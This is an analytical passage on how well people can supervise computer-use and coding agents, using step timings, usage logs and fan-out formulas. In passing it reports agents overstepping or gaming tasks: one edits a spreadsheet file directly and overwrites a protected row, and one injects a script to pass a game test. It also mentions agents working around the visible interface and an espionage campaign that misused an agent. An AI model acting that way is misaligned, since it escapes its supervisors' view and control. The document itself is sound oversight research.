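A person supervising a computer-use agent mostly waits. At 8.5 seconds a step, a 32-step task takes about four and a half minutes to watch, and for much of that time nothing on the screen moves. Many of the steps also achieve nothing. In *ComponentBench*, 55.8% of failed attempts ended with the agent repeating an action. In *OSWorld 2.0*, deliberate waiting made up 13.9% of all actions.

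*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), an interface-design study, asked 12 people what they do while an agent runs. Ten said they often watch it to catch errors or wrong assumptions, though this often felt like a waste of time. One had noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But eleven said they switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to predict how long a run would take, so they couldn't easily plan when to look back.

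This small study relies on what people remember doing and doesn't measure how many errors they missed, but it suggests a problem with the table of step times above. The 14-second response assumes that the supervisor notices a bad action within 2 seconds. If the supervisor has been reading email for a minute, an agent that takes 8.5 seconds per step can complete seven actions before anyone looks.

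Faster agents could be easier to supervise in one respect, because people are more likely to keep watching. A person may well watch a 90-second task from start to finish, but few would watch an agent take 12 minutes to change line spacing. The best pace for supervision is probably moderate, since very short steps leave people no time to react and very long ones encourage them to stop watching.

### Batches and scripts

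Average step times are most misleading when an agent performs several actions in one step. Many agents can now batch their actions, requesting a series of clicks and keystrokes at once and not looking at the screen again until the series ends. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 tool calls per workflow in *OSWorld 2.0* but took only 103 steps, or nearly five calls per step. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.6 calls per step.

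The researchers inserted a 3-second pause after each action, but commercial products don't have to. Shen and colleagues give an example of a short program that an agent might write to fill in a spreadsheet cell. It clicks the cell, waits 0.3 seconds, types a formula with 0.02 seconds between characters and presses Enter. The program's delays add up to about half a second, so a supervisor could see that something had happened but could not intervene between the click and the Enter key.

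Agents also bypass the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort in *OSWorld 2.0* writing code, calling other programs and editing files directly, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these methods and the graphical interface. Across 216 runs, the two models avoided the interface meant for users in about a third of tasks. In a task that involved adding approved purchases to an order form, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. Someone watching the spreadsheet window would probably have seen no change until the agent reopened the file.

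Graphical interfaces help supervisors partly because they spread a decision over several visible steps. In one *ComponentBench* task, the agent has to filter a list of invoices by payment status and currency, and neither choice takes effect until it clicks "Apply". If it picks the wrong currency, a supervisor has at least one more step in which to notice. A script can make both choices and apply them in a single command. If the product displays the script, the supervisor can still read it before it runs, but this is more like reviewing code than watching a screen.

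Scripts also let an agent act faster than its own reaction time allows. One test in *OSWorld 2.0* uses the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player has to jump over obstacles in time. An agent that needs several seconds per screenshot has little chance of playing it normally. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting into the page a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. A supervisor who wanted to stop the agent mid-game would also have needed to stop the script.

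### What an average step time leaves out

An agent's average speed isn't enough to show whether a person can supervise it. Suppose one agent clicks once every 8 seconds, while another performs five actions within a second and then reasons for 39 seconds. Both average 8 seconds per action. A supervisor who needs 14 seconds to react could stop the first agent after one further action, but the second agent would finish all five actions before the supervisor had understood its first action.

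The most useful measurement would be the full distribution of times between consecutive actions in the products people use, including consumer browser agents. It would have to count each action within a batch or script, since counting a batch as one step would hide bursts of fast actions. It should also record how long the user could see a planned action before it ran, because the agent's thinking time helps a supervisor only if the product shows what the agent is about to do. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because researchers choose the pauses, the permitted tools and the virtual machines.

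The shortest gaps between actions matter most. If even the shortest tenth of a product's gaps last several seconds, an attentive person can plausibly monitor one agent live and limit the damage from most mistakes. If many gaps last less than half a second, and these rapid bursts of actions include payments, messages or deletions, the supervisor would have to approve each burst before it starts.

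## How fast coding agents work

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a timestamped log of every session, so researchers can time them in everyday use as well as on benchmarks. In the largest set of these logs, the agents wrote text several times faster than anyone can read it but performed only two or three actions a minute. They spent more than half their working time waiting for a command or another tool to finish.

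### Text output and reading speed

A person who reads 250 words a minute, slightly more than Brysbaert's average, can keep up with

250 words per minute ÷ 0.75 words per token ÷ 60 seconds = 5.6 tokens per second

The earlier example of 100 tokens a second is 18 times that rate, but leading models are mostly slower in standard service. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes models' output speeds at different reasoning settings. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives 56 to 66 tokens a second for Astra and 56 to 69 for Fable, two models released in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives 45 to 52 for Astra, so the same model's speed can vary noticeably between measurements.

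Developers experience somewhat lower speeds. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, including the wait before the first token.

Customers can also pay for faster service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Fable 5.2 normally writes about as fast as Fable 5.1, its fast mode would reach roughly 140 to 170 tokens a second. The fastest option for a leading model is OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, according to *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Only selected customers could use it when OpenAI announced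 it in August.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, everyday use | 33.9 | 6 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Code, everyday use | 46.8 | 8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–66 | 8–12 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56–69 | 10–12 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62–79 | 11–14 | Artificial Analysis |
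| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 135 | OpenAI |

These speeds apply only while the model is writing. The agents in *TraceLab* produced 187 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, or about 19 tokens a second including waits for tools. That is a little over three times reading speed, so a supervisor still couldn't read everything, but would fall behind much more slowly than at the speeds in the table.

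Models can also spend a long time reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting took over three minutes to begin its answer. Pauses like this seem to be rare in ordinary coding, where only 1% of model calls lasted more than about 80 seconds.

### What a supervisor needs to read

Supervising an agent requires much less than reading everything it writes. The median step in *TraceLab* produced 214 tokens, or about 160 words, which would take 38 seconds to read. But much of an agent's output is reasoning (41% of the tokens in Codex's case), and a supervisor can dismiss many of its actions at a glance. The agents mostly ran commands, read files and edited files. Reading a file changes nothing, and Codex often made calls of about 40 tokens just to check on a command that was already running.

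Short commands can be hard to judge. A three-word command may run a script, and its effects depend on the few hundred lines the agent wrote into that script several steps earlier. A supervisor who skipped those lines because writing a file seemed harmless can't quickly assess the command. Skimming works best when each action, such as deleting a named folder, can be understood on its own.

Code also takes longer to understand than prose. A reader can usually understand a sentence from the ones before it, but the meaning of a line of code may depend on functions in other files and on values that exist only when the program runs. Suppose an agent changes a rule from "18 or over" to "over 18". A reviewer can read the new line in a second or two, but to judge it, they have to know how the program should treat someone who is exactly 18, and the code may not contain the answer. Reviewers also have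 to notice missing code, such as a check that a user has permission to see a record.

Kemerer and Paulk, who studied review rates, recommend reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Assuming 10 tokens to a line, that is about 0.56 tokens a second, a tenth of the reading speed for prose. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce 200 lines in 40 seconds, but a careful reviewer would need an hour to check them. This is a good reason to review an agent's code after its turn, before anyone merges it, and to monitor its commands live.

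### Actions per minute

The agents in *TraceLab* performed 432,510 actions in those 2,783 hours, an average of 2.6 a minute, or one every 23 seconds. The average interval is misleading because a few very long waits increase it. The table shows how widely the times vary. The 90th percentile is the value that nine out of ten cases don't exceed.

| *TraceLab* measure | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
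|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's time per step | 4.9 s | 11.5 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min |
| Tools' time per step | 0.1 s | 16.8 s | 10.0 s | 3.2 min |
| Length of a turn | 38 s | 4.3 min | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Actions per turn | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |

A typical step takes about 5 seconds, nearly all of which the model spends generating output. The hypothetical agent that found the password file worked at this pace, so a supervisor who needs 14 seconds to respond will also be two actions too late here. The agents performed about five actions a minute, excluding tool calls that lasted over a minute.

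Nine out of ten steps contained no more than two tool calls, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 averaged nearly five when it batched its actions in *OSWorld 2.0*. The count understates bursts, though, because a single shell command can chain several operations and the log records it as one call.

Half of all turns involved two actions or fewer, which a person could easily follow. But short turns make up little of the agents' working time. The shorter half of turns lasted at most 38 seconds each, while the average turn lasted 4.3 minutes, so the shorter half accounts for at most about 7% of the total. Most turns can therefore be easy to watch even if most of the work happens in turns too long to watch.

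The Codex logs also provide indirect evidence of how often people approved individual actions. Zhu and colleagues compared the time between Codex requesting a tool and receiving its result with the tool's own reported running time. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, was under a quarter of a second in 90% of calls. That is less than half the time people need to make a simple choice between two buttons, so at least these calls ran without a person considering them individually. The difference reached 10 seconds in the slowest 1% of calls, and the researchers suspect that approvals explain some of these delays.

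These developers may not be typical. Much of the data came from the researchers' own work on computer systems, which could involve longer experiments than most programming, and the researchers may trust agents more than other people do. Their logs are still better evidence about everyday use than benchmark runs, where nobody has a reason to approve an action or interrupt the agent.

### Waiting for tests, builds and other commands

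Tools took 59.8% of the agents' working time in *TraceLab*. The share is usually smaller in benchmarks, and the highest figure in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* was 48%. In *AgentCgroup*, coding tasks lasted 5 to 11 minutes. Tools took 13 to 24% of that time, and starting up the agent and its isolated environment took 31 to 48%.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. A benchmark task has to be small and self-contained so that researchers can run it many times, but a real project may take minutes to compile or hours to test. In *TraceLab*, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these took up 85% of all tool time. Claude's tool time was even more concentrated in long calls, and the 70% of its calls that finished in under a second took up less than 1% of the total.

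Codex spent about three quarters of its tool time in calls to `write_stdin`, which it often uses to wait for an earlier command. These calls made up about a quarter of the tool calls with usable timings, so the action rate counts many checks on earlier commands as new actions.

The 59.8% is an upper limit for tests and builds, because it also includes time spent waiting for other agents and for people to answer questions. The released data doesn't show the exact figure for tests and builds, since the researchers removed the text of the commands to protect users' privacy.

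*4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) describes work that faster models would barely speed up. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to help track down a fault in a graphics driver. The fix was a single line, but finding it took 24 experimental changes and 18 restarts of the operating system. Even if the model had written its suggestions instantly, each restart would have taken just as long.

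These waits give a supervisor time to catch up, but how far they get depends on what they need to read. During a one-minute build, a person can read 250 words of explanation but carefully review only about three lines of code. A command that deploys a program or modifies a database may be making changes the whole time it runs, so a supervisor who waits for it to finish before reading may be too late to stop it.

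### The espionage campaign's peak rate

The best-known figure for the speed of a coding agent comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers misused Claude Code against about thirty organisations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that at the peak of the attack the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The announcement originally said "thousands of requests per second", which overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.

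Even the corrected rate of two requests a second, or 120 a minute, is about 46 times the average for ordinary use in *TraceLab*. Nobody could review requests individually at that pace, because they would have only half a second for each one.

But we can't tell much from the figure about how fast a single agent works, because it is the peak for a whole operation and the announcement doesn't give the number of sessions running at the time. An agent that waits about 5 seconds for its model at each step can't make several requests a second one at a time, so many of the requests presumably ran in parallel or came in batches. The operators also weren't trying to supervise each request. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The case shows how fast agents can work when the people running them aren't supervising them closely, but it is weak evidence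 about a developer watching one session.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest source on how people supervise a coding agent. The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The study supports the less worried view of monitoring a single agent, as well as Anthropic's own view of oversight.

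The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across new model releases, so better models alone don't explain it. Users were probably also becoming more trusting and attempting more ambitious work. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests several possible reasons, including that the number of users doubled and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

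No one can follow a 45-minute turn in full. At the average rates in *TraceLab*, it would contain about 117 actions and 38,000 words, which would take two and a half hours to read. Turns this long were much more common among the *TraceLab* developers. About one in a hundred of their turns lasted 44 minutes or more. How likely a user is to have one therefore depends heavily on the kind of work they do.

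Although the median turn length has stayed stable, an agent could do more in 45 seconds than it did a few months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that faster models and agents that work in parallel both make turns shorter. Some turns are also short only because the user interrupted them.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic reasonably interprets as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". However, the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary users would come to supervise it in the same way.

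Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent or complaining that it is slow or doing too much. In 7% of interruptions, they already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption is evidence that the user was paying attention at that moment, but it often isn't evidence that they had caught a mistake.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less correction, or because they were checking less.

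Anthropic concludes that people give Claude less independence than it could handle. It contrasts the length of the 99.9th percentile turn with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to leave an agent unsupervised, since it would fail about half of those tasks.

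The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude classified 73% of these actions as having a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude sometimes counted actions that had no human involvement.

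In the study, 0.8% of actions, or one in 125, were irreversible. If the same share held for the agents in *TraceLab*, each would take an irreversible action about once every 48 minutes of work. Asking a person to approve each irreversible action would use their time better than having them watch for 48 minutes to catch one, provided that software can recognise these actions. The 48-minute figure is only a rough guide, since just under half of the API actions were software engineering and the rest came from fields such as customer service and finance.

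The API data has other weaknesses. Long series of actions count for more than short ones, because Anthropic sampled individual actions rather than whole jobs. Anthropic also can't see whether customers review the work later, and it can't reliably distinguish real payments from ones simulated in tests.

For live monitoring, the study is most useful as evidence that users have the opportunity to intervene. Most turns are short, the interrupt control works, and experienced users press it in about one turn in eleven. In the other ten, the user may have watched closely and approved of everything, missed a mistake, or not been watching, and the figures don't show which. They also don't include the time from a bad action to the interruption, which the intervention test requires.

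Anthropic could fill part of this gap with its existing logs. For each interruption in which the user corrected an error, it could find the first wrong action and count the seconds and further actions before the user stepped in. The result would cover only the mistakes that people caught. To learn how many they missed, researchers would have to plant known errors or review a sample of uninterrupted turns.

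### Newer usage figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but did not measure how well people supervised Claude. A typical session had about four turns. Claude averaged around 10 actions per turn, close to the *TraceLab* figure of 10.8. It also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take nearly 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

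People usually have less time than that between turns, or choose to take less. The median pause before a developer's next message in *TraceLab* was 1.4 minutes, long enough to read about 350 words. This figure and the average of 2,400 come from different groups of users, and a few very long outputs could inflate that average, so the typical shortfall is probably smaller than it appears. The developers could also have read some of the output while the agent was still working.

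The amount to read grows with the user's skill. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's instruction typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts are best able to judge an agent's work, but they have over five times as much to read after each instruction, which would take almost 13 minutes. Their sessions also succeeded more often, so they may not need to read as large a share of the output.

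On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Agents made the rest. A supervisor who follows the plan might notice that an agent has started on the wrong feature, but could easily miss a dangerous command.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This shift matters for live monitoring because a developer can review a code change before it takes effect, but a deployment may affect users as soon as the command runs. The analysis covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent as it works, makes up a substantial share of activity, but it hasn't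 yet measured that use in the same way.

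## How many agents one person can follow

A developer waiting several minutes for a build can start another agent, and then another. Each agent may be slow enough to follow on its own, but together they can do more than one person can watch. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle at once. For AI agents, fan-out is the number one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting or unattended for too long.

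### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator then needs some interaction time to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's attention:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

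A robot that needs 10 seconds of help after every 30 seconds alone has an attention demand of a quarter, so one person can run four of them. Fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 1 in the formula stands for the robot that the operator is helping while the others work alone. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then calculated interaction time from the two measurements. Interaction time is hard to measure directly because the operator spends part of it thinking.

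For a coding agent, we can use the length of a turn as the neglect time and the time a person takes to check the agent's work as the interaction time. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds. If turns last 45 seconds, about the median for Claude Code, fan-out is 45 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2.5 agents. If turns last 45 minutes, fan-out is 2,700 ÷ 30 + 1 = 91 agents.

A supervisor at the limit of 2.5 agents looks at each one 40% of the time. One person could keep 91 agents busy by checking each for 30 seconds every 45.5 minutes, but could hardly supervise them, because each agent would be unwatched 99% of the time. At the average rate in *TraceLab*, an agent produces about 38,000 words in a 45-minute turn, and the supervisor can read only about 125 words in 30 seconds.

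The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. A person who read all 38,000 words would need two and a half hours, and could follow only 1.3 agents instead of 91. Shorter turns would not change this figure, because the reading time would shrink along with the turn length.

Using the turn length as the neglect time can also overstate how long an agent can safely be left alone. A robot's neglect time ends when it starts to perform badly, but a turn continues until the agent stops, even if it is already making mistakes. An agent that starts deleting the wrong files in the third minute may carry on for another 42 minutes. A cautious supervisor would base the neglect time on how quickly a mistake could become permanent, and check each agent at least that often.

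| How the person supervises | Time alone | Time per check | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief check after each 45-second turn | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Brief check after each 45-minute turn | 45 minutes | 30 seconds | 91 |
| Never leaves an agent alone for more than 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Reads everything from each 45-minute turn | 45 minutes | 2.5 hours | 1.3 |

By the same arithmetic, Davenport's limit of ten agents would leave each one unmonitored for four and a half minutes between 30-second checks. That may be fine for agents that edit code in a separate copy of a project, but it is a long time for agents that can send payments.

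### What the robot studies found

Real robot teams have ranged from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. A lot depends on how much of the control and navigation the robots handle themselves. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) argue in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the interface matters too. A good display shortens each interaction, so one person can manage more robots even if the robots are no better.

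The basic formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. It assumes that the operator can turn to each robot as soon as it needs help, so the engineer Mary Cummings and colleagues added the time robots spend waiting for the operator's attention. Goodrich and colleagues added the time it takes to switch between robots. Switching probably adds a lot of time with coding agents, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was asked to do. If this adds 15 seconds to the 30-second check, fan-out falls from 2.5 to 2 for 45-second turns and from 91 to 61 for 45-minute turns.

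The model also omits false alarms. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the model describes ideal conditions, in which the operator attends to the robots one after another and nothing calls for attention needlessly. Agents that ask unnecessary questions take up time the supervisor could have spent on an agent with a real problem.

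Even with such corrections, the common formulas overestimated fan-out in later experiments, partly because neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator believes it can. The two can also differ for coding agents. A user who trusts an agent to work alone for 45 minutes may be right about its ability, or may not have seen it fail yet.

Simulations of robot teams also suggest that it is a mistake to give one person as many robots as they can handle, because operators with some spare capacity could outperform those working at or near their limit. A supervisor fully occupied with routine checks has no time to respond when two agents go wrong at once.

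These results don't give a number for AI agents. An operator can often judge a robot's progress from its position on a map, but a supervisor usually has to read a coding agent's output to judge its progress. So if the supervisor is supposed to understand the agents' work, the ceiling of 12 to 16 robots is more likely too high for coding agents than too low.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

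The most detailed figures on how many agents people run come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. It draws on usage logs, employment records, calendars, staff surveys and 17 interviews.

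Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains how the researchers calculated the ratio of agent hours to employee hours. For agent hours, they counted only sessions that employees ran themselves, including the hours of any subagents (agents that another agent starts). They included time spent generating text and using tools, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employee hours, they multiplied the number of staff by 40 hours a week. In the research teams alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

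The six-to-one ratio compares agent hours with employee hours, so it does not mean that a typical employee watches six agents. For an employee who works 40 hours a week, it comes to 240 agent hours. That would average six agents running at a time if they worked only during office hours, or 1.4 if they worked day and night. An agent with five subagents also counts as six, although the employee may deal with only one of them. The count leaves out only the longest waits, so it may also include shorter periods when an agent was doing nothing.

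Other choices make the ratio understate the total work agents do. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that the ratio excludes fleets of agents that run entirely on their own. The combined hours of autonomous and interactive agents had already passed employees' hours in March.

Supervision had been closer a year earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months before. Staff preferred to hand over work they could easily check, which keeps the interaction time in the formula short. But one researcher already ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem.

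### What the 80% figure means

The workforce study also contains a figure that seems to show the opposite problem, with agents waiting for people, but news reports disagree about what it measures. According to the text of *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. The article's summary instead gives the figure as 80% of session delays.

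These are very different claims. In a 100-minute session, the first would mean the agent waited 80 minutes for a person and worked for at most 20. If the second is true, the agent might work for 90 minutes and lose 10 to delays, 8 of which people caused.

The first reading is probably correct. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* and 华尔街见闻 both describe the figure as a share of time in interactive sessions. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who studies system failures, likewise takes the study to show that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, in his essay *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

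Even so, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how overloaded the staff were, because the waiting may include nights. An agent that works for an hour, finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning has waited for 15 of 16 hours, or 94% of the time, without anyone neglecting it. The 6-to-1 ratio leaves out waits this long, but it is unclear whether the 80% figure does too. If it does, the waits would come from meetings, lunch and time spent on other agents, and the figure would be much stronger evidence that people are the bottleneck.

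The answer also affects how to read the 6-to-1 ratio. If both figures covered the same hours, the agents would have spent 80% of their six hours waiting and worked for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. That would be much less striking, though the agents could still have produced a large volume of output.

Employees may also leave agents waiting on purpose. The fan-out formula counts waiting as a failure because idle robots are expensive. An idle coding session costs very little, so an employee can reasonably open ten and return to each when convenient. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

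### More output than anyone can read

An agent waiting for a person can't do any damage until the person replies. The workforce study partly supports the relaxed view, because most of the time Anthropic's interactive agents are not getting ahead of the staff. But when the agents do work, they produce more than the staff can read.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an average employee in each department would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results and compares them with a 40-hour week:

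| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed reading speed, it would take 424 hours to read the output, which is about 6.4 million words. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read all week without sleeping would get through less than half of it.

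The estimate is rough. It converts all output tokens into words, including reasoning and routine commands that a supervisor can skip. But much of an engineer's output is presumably code, which is slower to review than prose. The estimate may be more accurate for a legal or marketing team, because somebody often needs to read the whole contract or press release.

An engineer with ten hours a week for reading could cover about one word in 42 of the output, so someone or something has to choose which parts to read. If the agent chooses, by summarizing its own work, the engineer relies on it to mention its own mistakes. Tests and other automated checks avoid this problem for the errors they cover, but they can't show that the agent built the wrong thing.

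When an agent stops for human input as designed, a reply doesn't show that anyone reviewed its work. An employee with six waiting agents can type "continue" to all of them in under a minute without looking at what they did.

Some evidence suggests that unread code is no worse than other code. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, they found no difference in how often developers deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is reassuring about everyday quality, but it is weaker evidence about rare harmful actions, such as exposing a password, which may leave no trace in the code that survives.

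### Managing agents as a job

Employees have responded partly by spending more time managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It grew from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that 20% of answers to an open-ended survey question in April about how AI had changed people's work described a move towards "managing Claudes".

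Only some of this meta-work is supervision. An automated classifier labeled a sample of 2,000 sessions from one-line summaries. It counted a session as meta-work if it involved tasks such as writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing other agents' work, building dashboards, or documenting how to work with agents. The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much time people spent on these tasks.

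Much of the effort goes into reducing how much a person has to look at. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and setups where one agent reviews another's output. Such tools can raise fan-out considerably, because the person checks one summary instead of ten sessions. But if the sorting agent wrongly treats a request as trivial, the person may never see it.

The supervisor has to sort the agents' requests because the agents are poor at showing which ones matter. One engineer in the study compared them to children who announce "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with the same concern as a child with a bleeding finger. The fan-out formula doesn't account for these false alarms. Ten requests that all look urgent take longer to deal with than ten that arrive in order of importance, and the supervisor may reach the serious one last.

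Hochstein connects this to older research on automation, which holds that machines need to keep track of what their human partners are doing and choose a good moment to interrupt. An agent can't choose well if it doesn't know whether its user is dealing with an emergency elsewhere. A product could partly address this with a simple rule, such as showing requests to delete data before questions about formatting.

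### How people supervise large runs

People stop supervising a run agent by agent once it involves hundreds of agents or changes. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion would have taken one person ten hours, and the first check would have been ten hours old by the end. At the same rate, checking 10,000 agents would take 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. Individual checks also might not have revealed that the agents in the OpenAI test were exchanging messages. Software that monitored the traffic between them would have been better suited to finding this.

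One person can sometimes supervise a large job by tracking its results. In April 2026, an Anthropic engineer set Claude to work on a persistent type of error in the company's API. The State of AI reports that Claude worked alone, made over 800 fixes and cut the error rate to a thousandth of its earlier level. The engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Reviewing each fix for ten minutes would have taken 133 hours, but one person can follow the error rate all day. The rate would quickly reveal a fix that made the errors worse, but not one that solved the error and weakened security.

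In other runs, an agent is the supervisor. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours, with a separate Claude Code session as their manager. For each feature, the manager started a new agent, approved its plan and waited while the agent wrote and tested the code and recorded the app on a simulated phone. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then reviewed the change. The agent fixed the problems they found, and the manager merged the result and started the next feature.

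This run used few agents at once, since only one feature was in progress at a time, but it shows how a person can leave agents alone for a whole night without any of them waiting for approval. The models worked for 26% of the time, and much of the rest went on tests, builds and other waits, so the run was slow enough for a person to follow. Nobody needed to, because the manager handled every decision. But each feature was added to the app before the next began, so a flaw that both reviewers missed could have affected everything built on it.

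Anthropic's interactive agents are a much larger case, although they are not a single coordinated run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports 5,300 employees, based on the company's registration filing for 30 September. At that size, six agent hours for every employee hour would be nearly 1.3 million agent hours a week, or about 7,600 agents running day and night. Thousands of people share the supervision, but each mainly sees their own agents. If agents belonging to different employees interfere with each other, it may not be clear who should notice.

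### What other companies' data could settle

Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff build the agents and get early access to new models. One interviewee also described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users overall average 20 hours a week with the tool, a twelfth of the 240 agent hours per employee in the workforce study. The two figures may count hours differently, but ordinary users probably run far fewer agents at once.

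Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Interviews can show that a manager now oversees agents, but not how many agents run at once or how much of their work the manager reads.

Logs from a range of companies could help show how many agents one person can follow. The most useful basic measure would be how many agents each person has running at once during working hours, with subagents counted separately. Analysts would need to separate the time agents spend waiting for a person on nights and weekends from waits during working hours, so that they don't mistake time off for overload. Companies could also record whether a person opened an agent's output before sending the next instruction, to distinguish agents that people check from those they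 only restart.

None of these measures shows how many agents are too many. To find out, companies would have to plant known errors in agents' work and compare how many errors people catch, and how quickly, when they supervise one, three or ten agents. If people caught nearly as many errors with ten agents as with one, Davenport's limit would be too strict. If their performance fell sharply at three, the formula's figure of 2.5 would be close to the real limit.

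Some of this information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI labs report how well they oversee their agents' actions, and says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Comparable figures from companies that don't sell agents would be even more informative, because those companies have less reason to present heavy use as a success.

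## Whether people catch a bad action when they have time to look

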